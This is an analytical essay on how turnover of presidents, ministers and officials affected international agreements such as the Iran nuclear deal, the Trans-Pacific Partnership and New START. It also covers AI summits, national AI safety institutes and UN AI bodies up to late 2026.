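In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. Majorities in both houses opposed it, so the Senate would not have approved it as a treaty. A resolution of the UN Security Council endorsed the deal, but American sanctions relief depended on waivers that the president had to keep renewing.

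The Iran nuclear deal depended on the US president regularly renewing sanctions waivers. Trump kept the waivers in place for more than a year after taking office. In May 2018, soon after replacing his secretary of state and national security adviser with opponents of the deal, he announced that he would stop renewing them. He could do so without a notice period or a vote. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits.

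Britain, France and Germany tried to preserve the deal. The EU forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions, and the three governments set up a payment channel for trade with Iran. Large companies left Iran anyway, because access to the American market and banking system was worth far more to them. The payment channel completed one transaction before it closed. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year after Trump's announcement, then began to exceed them step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%.

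Biden tried and failed to bring the United States back into the Iran nuclear deal. His administration began with what The World's *The leftovers* called "negotiations about negotiations". Indirect talks opened in Vienna in April 2021. In June Iran elected a more hostile president, Ebrahim Raisi, whose government replaced the negotiators, and the talks stopped for five months. Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later American president would leave the deal again. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed in 2022. In September 2025 the UN restored its sanctions at the request of Britain, France and Germany.

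A new American president did not bring the fresh start that the theory of leader-specific punishment would have predicted. Iran had learned that his successor might reverse everything. By then it also had new centrifuges and knowledge that no agreement could take away, so even a full return to the old terms would not have restored the old situation.

### The Trans-Pacific Partnership goes on with eleven members

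Twelve countries around the Pacific signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016. Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017, in his first week in office. The agreement could not enter into force unless countries that produced at least 85% of the group's economic output ratified it, and the United States alone produced about 60%. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had said after Trump's election that the agreement would be "meaningless" without the United States.

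Japan then led the effort to save the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The eleven remaining countries kept almost the whole text and suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property. The United States had demanded most of the suspended provisions, such as long protection for the test data behind certain medicines, and the others had accepted them to gain better access to its market. Suspending the provisions instead of deleting them allowed the eleven to restore them if the United States came back. The eleven also dropped the rule that the ratifying countries had to account for 85% of the signatories' combined GDP, so that six ratifications would be enough.

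The eleven signed the revised agreement in March 2018, and it entered into force on 30 December, less than two years after the American withdrawal. Chile and Malaysia both changed government within about two months of signing and did not ratify until 2022, but the new threshold let the agreement take effect without them. New Zealand's Labour Party had criticised the original agreement in opposition, but it took office during the talks among the eleven and signed the revised one. Britain joined in December 2024.

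The United States might have stayed out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership whoever had won in 2016. Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, also opposed the agreement, and leaders in Congress had declined to hold a vote on it while Obama was still president. But the change of government meant that the other countries found out sooner. Clinton might have asked to renegotiate and left them waiting for years, whereas Trump's abrupt exit made it clear that they would have to go ahead without the United States.

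### New START: rescued in 2021, expired in 2026

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed inspections to verify compliance. Its ten-year term ran until 5 February 2021, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years.

Russia wanted to extend New START by the full five years without conditions. It feared an unlimited arms race with the United States, according to OSW (2021), a Polish research institute. Trump's first administration did not seriously pursue talks for three years. It then demanded that China take part, and later offered a one-year extension in exchange for a freeze on all warheads with new verification. Russia refused the verification terms. When Biden took office on 20 January 2021, the treaty was due to expire in 16 days.

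*U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that Biden's decision to seek a five-year extension of New START became public on 21 January 2021. He and President Putin spoke on 26 January, and their governments exchanged notes the same day. Russian officials had warned that their parliament might need weeks or months, but both houses approved the extension in less than a day. Putin signed it into law on 29 January, and a final exchange of notes completed the process on 3 February, two days before the treaty was due to expire.

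This was possible because the 2010 text already contained the option to extend, so Biden did not need Senate approval. Russia had also held the same position for years, so only the United States had to change its position. But Russia immediately dropped its offer of a one-year warhead freeze, which it had tied to Trump's proposal. Trump's former negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, said that the five-year extension gave up all American leverage, and Senator Jim Risch predicted that Putin would now refuse further talks. The two governments did start talks on a successor that summer. The United States broke them off after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so nobody can say whether a shorter extension would have produced more.

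The treaty then weakened without a change of president in either country. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. Both still appear to have kept roughly to the treaty's limits. American officials found no large-scale Russian activity above those limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

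In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. Trump's return to office was one cause of this outcome, but the treaty could not be extended a second time, so any president would have needed a new agreement with Russia while it was at war in Ukraine. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. By December there were still no negotiations on limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

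### Why some of these agreements lasted

| Agreement | Legal form and stage when the new president acted | Could others continue without the United States? | Working institution | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea | Treaty, nearly finished draft | Yes, though seabed mining stalled | UN conference and secretariat | 172 parties, without the United States |
| Biological weapons protocol | Treaty, chairman's draft | No, talks needed consensus | Negotiating group only | Abandoned in 2001 |
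| Paris Agreement | Treaty in force, joined by executive agreement | Yes | Secretariat and annual conferences | In force, without the United States |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment, in operation | Only for about a year | International inspectors and a joint commission | Collapsed |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | Treaty, signed but not in force | Yes, after changing the entry rule | None yet | Revised version in force since 2018 |
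| New START | Treaty in force, approved by the Senate, near expiry | No | Joint commission, not meeting since 2020 | Extended in 2021, expired in 2026 |

Whether an agreement survived was more closely linked to its dependence on the United States than to its legal form. Without the United States, the eleven Pacific countries could still lower tariffs for one another, and coastal states could still recognise one another's waters. American sanctions could block most of what Iran's European partners had to offer it. New START had only two members, so it could not continue if either left.

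Legal form had more influence on how quickly the United States could join or leave an agreement. Biden needed 30 days to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which Trump had left without asking Congress. Presidents of both parties have supported joining the Law of the Sea convention over three decades, but it has not won the 67 Senate votes it needs. If one president can leave an agreement easily, a later president can usually rejoin it easily, unless another country's position has changed in the meantime, as Iran's had.

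The stage an agreement had reached mainly affected how much of it the other countries could save. The Pacific countries had a finished text and could reuse nearly all of it within a year. The biological weapons negotiators had a disputed draft and no way to vote on it. The Law of the Sea draft was close enough to completion for other states to adopt it over American objections, although the Reagan administration had spent 1981 trying to prevent that.

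Institutions did little to keep a government in an agreement it was determined to leave. Inspectors kept working in Iran after May 2018, but their favourable reports did not persuade Trump to rejoin the nuclear deal. New START's joint commission was no help once the parties stopped meeting. Institutions were more useful afterwards. The UN Secretary-General could reopen talks on the seabed rules in 1990 because his office had a standing role and did not change hands with national elections, and the climate conferences gave Biden a process to rejoin.

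An agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of frontier AI models would be as exposed as New START was to either government's decision to stop taking part. An agreement among many governments on how to test such models would probably be harder to sustain without the United States than the Trans-Pacific Partnership was. The eleven countries left in the Partnership could still open their markets to one another, but states without leading AI companies would have few advanced models to test if the United States left and its companies stopped cooperating.

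## New negotiators, ministries and chairs under an unchanged government

Governments replace negotiators and advisers far more often than they are voted out. They also move subjects between ministries and change the instructions of people who stay in their posts. These changes do not alter a state's legal commitments, but they can delay a negotiation, change its subject or end it.

### What a departing negotiator takes away

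A replacement negotiator first needs authority. Signing a treaty usually requires full powers in the new person's name, and even in ordinary talks the other side wants to know whether the replacement can agree to terms or has to ask first. Governments can themselves be wrong about whether a replacement has the authority to act. In November 2026 the White House announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Sean Cairncross as acting national cyber director. Four days later an official explained that Davies could not act while awaiting Senate confirmation, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would fill in, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

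Successors also lack knowledge that nobody wrote down. They can read the draft and the minutes, but these may not explain why a clause is vague, which demands the other side made only for show, or what somebody promised in private. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy had his brother Robert privately assure the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Only a handful of American officials knew, not including Vice-President Lyndon Johnson. The missiles were gone by April 1963. If Kennedy had died before then, Johnson would have inherited a promise he had never heard of, although Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, who stayed on in the cabinet, knew about it and could have told him.

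Replacing a negotiator also means losing the personal trust that lets negotiators try out ideas without committing their governments. During a walk in the Jura mountains in July 1982, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, the American and Soviet negotiators on medium-range missiles, sketched a compromise that neither government had told them to offer. Two people who had just met would probably not have risked it. But both governments rejected the compromise, so trust between negotiators does not guarantee an agreement.

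Finally, the new negotiator may have to obtain internal clearance again. Several agencies usually approve a negotiating position, and on frontier AI these might include those responsible for trade, defence, intelligence and export controls. Their approval formally remains in force when the negotiator leaves, but a new negotiator often wants to review the position before defending it, and any agency that lost the first argument can then reopen it. Reagan's officials halted the Law of the Sea talks in 1981 for a similar review, though on a much larger scale.

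These losses are smaller if a deputy stays, and smaller still if the work consists of technical documents that many people have edited. Replacing officials is a particular problem in AI because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account that the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American safety institute, after realising that he had once worked for the AI company Anthropic.

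### American AI officials in 2026

The second Trump administration changed the holders of three important AI posts during 2026.

| Post | Who left | Who followed |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI adviser | David Sacks, March | Jay Clayton, October |
| Head of CAISI | Collin Burns, by April | Chris Fall, April |
| Head of CAISI | Chris Fall, July | Arvind Raman, acting |
| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross, November | Jay Clayton, acting |

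Sacks, a technology investor, said on 26 March that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a status that allows at most 130 days of work in a 12-month period. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* explains that the limit applies to days worked. A part-time adviser can therefore stay much longer than 130 calendar days, and Sacks had held the role since December 2024. He became co-chair of a presidential advisory council on science and continued to advise Trump on AI, so the administration kept at least some of what he knew.

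Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, announced in June that he would leave at the end of that month. Sacks credited him with work on "international diplomacy" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*), so Krishnan is the most likely of these officials to have taken knowledge of foreign talks with him.

Fall resigned from CAISI in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The acting head, Arvind Raman, was also new. He directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier. Sacks's post was still vacant at that point (Financial Express, *Who is Chris Fall?*).

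In September Trump promised to appoint a new AI adviser. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, called this an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity. On 4 October Trump named Clayton to the post, which had been empty for just over six months. Clayton would also lead a new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By late November he was director of national intelligence, AI adviser and acting cyber director at the same time.

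There is no public evidence that these departures delayed any international work, including meetings and publications. Delays would be most likely to show in the international network of safety institutes, because its American member, CAISI, had three heads in about four months. The network still met in Seoul that summer, around the time Fall left, and finished its first joint guidance on testing AI models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the United States among the members and describes the guidance as building on an existing NIST document. Technical staff probably did most of this work, and they had not changed. American and Chinese officials were also able to hold the first round of their new AI dialogue in September without a White House AI adviser, because the Treasury led the talks.

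Outside observers can see missed deadlines but not proposals that nobody made because a post was vacant, so this evidence is incomplete. The United States may have taken less initiative abroad during its six months without a senior adviser, but there would be no way to tell.

### Moving AI to another office

The clearest interruption to international work that autumn came in September, when the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British safety institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A change of leadership does not explain the request, because Cairncross ran the office for another two months.

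The choice of office may explain more. A standards agency benefits from comparing its tests with those of foreign partners, while an office responsible for cyber defence has reason to repair American systems before anyone abroad learns how a new model could be used to attack them. Officials in the two offices could agree on the facts about a model and still give the British different answers. However, the cyber office may have only relayed a decision that the White House would have made anyway.

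The interruption was partial and fairly short. The British institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said conversations with the Americans had made him confident of future access, and added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

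By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A White House official said that three of the agency's senior officials would move from the Commerce Department to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The official blamed problems in coordinating with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Six weeks later Cairncross was leaving. CAISSI's foreign partners therefore had to keep track of a reorganisation and new superiors, even if they still dealt with the same engineers.

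Clayton, an intelligence official, now leads American AI policy. He has called super intelligence a "national security issue" and opposes pausing its development (KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Trump's list of groups that the new task force would deal with included consumers, religious organisations and AI companies but no foreign governments. The task force's charter gives it 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role (The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force*). If that period began with the announcement, the report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

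Intelligence officials would probably give more attention to hacking, stolen models and incidents, and less to published test methods. They might also favour partners with whom the United States already shares secrets, which would suit Britain better than Kenya, though both belong to the network of institutes. Clayton had been in the post for only two months by December, so this is a guess based on the kind of work such offices do.

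### The digital trade reversal of 2023

A government can also stop a negotiation by keeping its negotiators but narrowing their mandate. In Putnam's terms, it shrinks its own win-set. The foreign side then finds that the same delegation can no longer accept, or even defend, its own earlier proposals.

The United States reversed its position on software rules that could have affected AI regulation while its president and trade representative stayed the same. Since 2019 a large group of World Trade Organization members had been negotiating on electronic commerce. The first Trump administration had proposed rules to protect the free flow of data across borders, stop governments from requiring companies to store data locally, and protect source code, the human-readable instructions in which programmers write software. The Biden administration maintained these proposals for more than two and a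 half years. In October 2023 Katherine Tai, who had been Biden's US Trade Representative since March 2021, withdrew American support for them.

The source code rule mattered most for AI. The version in the agreement that replaced NAFTA bars the United States, Mexico and Canada from demanding a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software in the country. Regulators may still require access for a specific investigation or inspection. Critics argued that the rule would prevent routine audits of AI systems before they reached the market, because an audit of every product is not a specific investigation. Supporters replied that the exception was wide enough, and that without the rule governments could force companies to hand over their technology. Neither side could be sure how the rule would apply to a frontier model, because its behaviour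 depends mostly on its weights. These are numbers the model acquires in training, and they are not source code in the ordinary sense.

Tai's office said Congress needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies. Democrats were split: Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted stricter regulation of those companies, welcomed the decision, but Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the committee responsible for trade, called it a win for China. In November the administration also held off on agreeing to digital trade rules in separate talks with Asian and Pacific countries.

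The WTO negotiations continued, and in July 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led them, published a text that left out the disputed rules on data flows and source code. The United States, which had been the strongest advocate of those rules before dropping them, still declined to support the weaker text.

The United States kept this position when the White House changed parties in 2021. It dropped the position in the middle of a presidential term because opponents of it had prevailed in a debate among Democrats about large technology companies.

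Trump's position on China moved faster and in the opposite direction. On 29 September 2026 he said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, and less than two months later the two reached their understanding on military uses. A change of advisers isn't needed to explain the shift, because such understandings depend mainly on what Trump wants at the time.

### Waiting for the EU's mandate, 2022–23

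Talks can also stall because a party does not have a mandate yet. The Council of Europe committee that drafted the AI convention first met in April 2022, and its chair circulated an early draft that summer. But the European Commission had no authority to negotiate for the EU. It asked EU governments for a mandate in August and wanted the committee to postpone work on the text until they granted it. The governments approved the mandate on 21 November, and the committee took up a revised draft in January 2023.

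The committee could hardly have gone ahead without the EU, to which 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members belong. The convention overlapped with the AI Act, which the EU was then drafting, and EU members cannot simply negotiate for themselves the parts of an international agreement that may affect the EU's common rules. The missing document in Brussels therefore affected all 27 countries.

Even with a mandate, the Commission had to keep the convention compatible with the AI Act, on which the EU's legislators reached a deal only in December 2023. Until then, it had little to offer in the convention talks on points the legislators had not settled. The committee negotiating the convention was instructed to finish by mid-November 2023 but finished in March 2024.

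It is hard to say how much of this delay came from the mandate. The dispute over whether the convention should cover private companies lasted until the end, and the United States would have fought over it whatever the EU's timetable. The postponement in late 2022 is easier to attribute to the mandate, and it delayed the talks by a few months at most. No election or change of Commission caused it. Negotiators who deal with the EU can plan for such a delay because every new subject needs a mandate, whereas Tai's reversal came with little warning.

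### The United Nations without a successor to Guterres

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His term ends on 31 December, so he will be out of office for nearly eleven months of that period. He told the news agency AFP that he would advise his successor to make sure AI was properly regulated, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

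By 4 December there was no successor to advise. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, and a recommendation needs at least nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had only one permanent member against her, but her eight votes in favour were one short of the minimum (Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*).

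No Secretary-General has left without a replacement, and the UN Charter has no rule for what happens if one does. Officials were preparing contingency plans, and outside campaigners had listed possible solutions, from appointing an acting Secretary-General to extending Guterres's term (The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*). An acting Secretary-General could keep the organisation running but would have little standing to press the United States and China for a framework on AI.

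Two UN bodies on AI do not depend on particular office-holders. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI, and governments then discuss it in the Dialogue. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes this arrangement as turning evidence into direction for policymakers. The experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, independently of the UN. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 under two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva the following week (EIN Presswire,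 *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). The resolution provides for a second Dialogue in New York in 2027.

A vacancy on 1 January would therefore not cancel the panel's next report or the New York meeting, but it could weaken both. The Secretary-General's staff support the panel, the UN is short of money after American funding cuts, and a caretaker may be reluctant to move people or funds to a new programme. The next Secretary-General will also propose replacements for the panel's current experts.

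The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote but has opposed the panel since. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it cannot close either body on its own. But it can veto candidates for the next Secretary-General, and could block one who promised to pursue Guterres's plan.

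That plan has much less formal support than the panel or the Dialogue. Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use both bodies to work towards common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared testing methods and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). But his one-year deadline is a personal appeal, and no resolution obliges his successor to repeat it.

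A UN Secretary-General's initiative can outlast the person who began it. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar started informal talks on seabed mining and left office at the end of 1991. His successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, continued the talks until they produced the 1994 agreement, although by then they had American support.

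## AI summits and safety institutes through changes of government in Washington and London

The AI summits have even less formal support than the UN's panel and dialogue. No resolution created the series, it has no secretariat, and each host government picks the themes and leads the drafting. The British and American safety institutes have staff and budgets, but a minister can rename or move either without a vote. The governments of Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden set up their institutes in November 2023, the month of the first summit. Both leaders had left office by the end of January 2025, so there is now almost two years of evidence about what their successors kept.

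### Who signed the summit declarations

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed (Biden) | Signed (Sunak) | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024, leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Signed (Biden) | Signed (Sunak) | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Declined (Trump) | Declined (Starmer) | Signed |
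| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed (Trump) | Signed (Starmer) | Signed |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. They also promised to hold more summits and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

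At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries listed in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) were the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China signed neither text. Sunak called a general election on the second day of the summit and lost it six weeks later.

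At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain both refused to sign the agreement. Sixty-one other countries signed it, including China, India, Japan and Canada, according to IT Pro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly help the companies already in the lead. He also warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American firms. Biden's administration had signed at both earlier summits, and Trump had been president for three weeks, so the change of administration is the obvious explanation for the American refusal.

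A change of government explains Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement less well. Keir Starmer's Labour government had been in office for seven months, and Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. If the election had decided British policy in Paris, Britain would have been expected to show more enthusiasm for international rules than it had under Sunak. British officials objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) notes that they denied following the Americans. That denial is weak evidence, because a British government that wanted to stay close to a new president would probably have denied it too.

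A year later, both governments signed the New Delhi Declaration under the same two leaders. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported 88 endorsements when the declaration came out. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, from 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

The American view of global governance had not softened. At the New Delhi summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. The summit declarations had changed much more than the American position. The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "risk" more than a dozen times, while the New Delhi text does not use "risk", "safety" or "frontier" at all. It endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and takes note of several voluntary platforms.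 MeriTalk found that this framing matched the Trump administration's positions.

The companies' pledges changed in the same way. In Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define which risks from their models they would consider intolerable. In New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them better in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but the official outcome left these risks out.

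The lists of signatories are a poor guide to the effects of turnover. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text. Those 26 included Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Indonesia, all of which had changed leader in between. Nigeria and Turkey, the two that did not endorse it, had kept the same presidents. China signed three of the four declarations, with Xi Jinping in power throughout.

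Turnover probably had more influence on what the declarations contained. Indian officials who wanted an American signature had to write a text that the Trump administration could accept, and after Vance's speech in Paris they knew roughly what that was. The United States therefore returned to the series, but the summits no longer dealt with the subject of the first one.

### What the new names changed at the safety institutes

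Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Under Sunak it was supposed to study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, but he removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit and added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office.

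In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, Fuelle and Lang (2025) interpreted the new name as a move away from existential risk and towards national security. The institute's later statements fit Kyle's account better. In November 2026, 21 months after the renaming, it warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it was highly uncertain about the pace (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). Loss of control, the most extreme risk in the 2023 remit, was therefore still on its agenda.

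In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign models and oppose what the administration saw as overregulation abroad. The institute stayed within NIST, though its first director had left in February.

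The change of administration explains this renaming well, since Lutnick presented it as a break with Biden's policy. But much of the technical work that foreign partners cared about continued. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that both the American and British institutes were still testing the security of its own systems.

The partners lost more in 2026, under the same president. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the American institute had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on model safety had stopped. The institute's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics feared that having its officials report to the White House would let politics influence the findings, while others hoped it would bring the institute more attention and money.

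### The network and Carnegie's prediction

At the Seoul summit, the same ten countries and the EU also agreed to coordinate their research on AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Kenya and all of them except Germany and Italy launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election.

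The Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024), an essay from the following month, suggested that the network might keep functioning under Trump, despite his general dislike of multilateral bodies. It cited the momentum from the launch, the American institute's support in both parties, and the institute's fit with an "America First" policy. If the United States did not test its own companies' models, the essay argued, institutes in Britain, the EU or Singapore would do it instead.

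The prediction was right about the network. In May 2026 it was operating as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a release from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT. It met in Seoul that summer and finished its joint guidance on testing. By then South Korea had also changed government. Yoon Suk Yeol, who co-hosted the 2024 summit with Sunak, had lost the presidency through impeachment, and his old opponent Lee Jae-myung had succeeded him.

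Carnegie's essay was less accurate about the American institute, which it described as secure. The institute survived, but with a new purpose, little money and a series of heads who each served only briefly. In September 2026 the White House also reasoned from the "America First" premise that Americans should test American models, and concluded that the British should have to wait.

The network may have survived because it requires little of its members. Institutes can agree on how to design a test without showing each other any models, and voters are unlikely to care. The network might not survive if its members began sharing unreleased models or setting common limits.

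### Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Britain changed prime minister twice between the Bletchley summit and December 2026. Sunak, a Conservative, had made AI safety a personal project. He left the institute, the summit series, an April 2024 memorandum with the American institute, and a partnership with Canada on the science of AI safety. None of these required a law, so his successor, Starmer, could have dropped any of them without legal consequences.

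Starmer largely kept Britain's existing commitments but changed the emphasis. According to Jackson, his government's plan for AI, published in January 2025, concentrated on growth and scarcely mentioned safety. Soon after the election, Kyle had told technology companies that a coming bill would deal with large language models and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers. Two years later the institute was still part of the technology ministry, without the legal protection Labour had promised.

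Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham, also from Labour, succeeded him on 20 July. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on his first day, although research on supporting coalitions suggests that a successor from the same party will change little. Most of DSIT's work went to an enlarged business ministry, while AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government. Burnham also scrapped Starmer's plan for a digital identity system, the most conspicuous change that week. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) described the week as significantly reshaping technology policy.

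The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and the former government adviser Matt Clifford called the decision a big mistake. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites industry estimates of a potential six-month delay. But the move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the centre of government also gained a new AI taskforce and responsibility for AI strategy.

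Burnham also kept the junior AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, so foreign counterparts who had dealt with him under Starmer did not have to start again with someone new. Burnham dismissed the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, but promoted Narayan, who became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. In May, under Starmer, Narayan had signed a memorandum with Australia's new safety institute on sharing information about frontier models and possibly exchanging staff. In October, under Burnham, he was answering questions about British access to American models.

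The partnership with Canada is the clearest case of a British commitment that survived turnover. Sunak's government and Justin Trudeau's announced it in May 2024, and Burnham's and Mark Carney's renewed it in October 2026, after two changes of prime minister in Britain and one in Canada. The joint statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, adds work on security standards that each country could recognise, more sharing of sensitive information, and regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and test methods. The two governments will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations.

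The partnership's survival is not very surprising, because neither country has much to gain by leaving and each wants a partner other than the United States. The statement also commits them mainly to exchange and explore. The partnership would face a harder test if one country had to delay a product or reveal a secret for the other's sake.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", to a committee of senior MPs. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails:

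- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.
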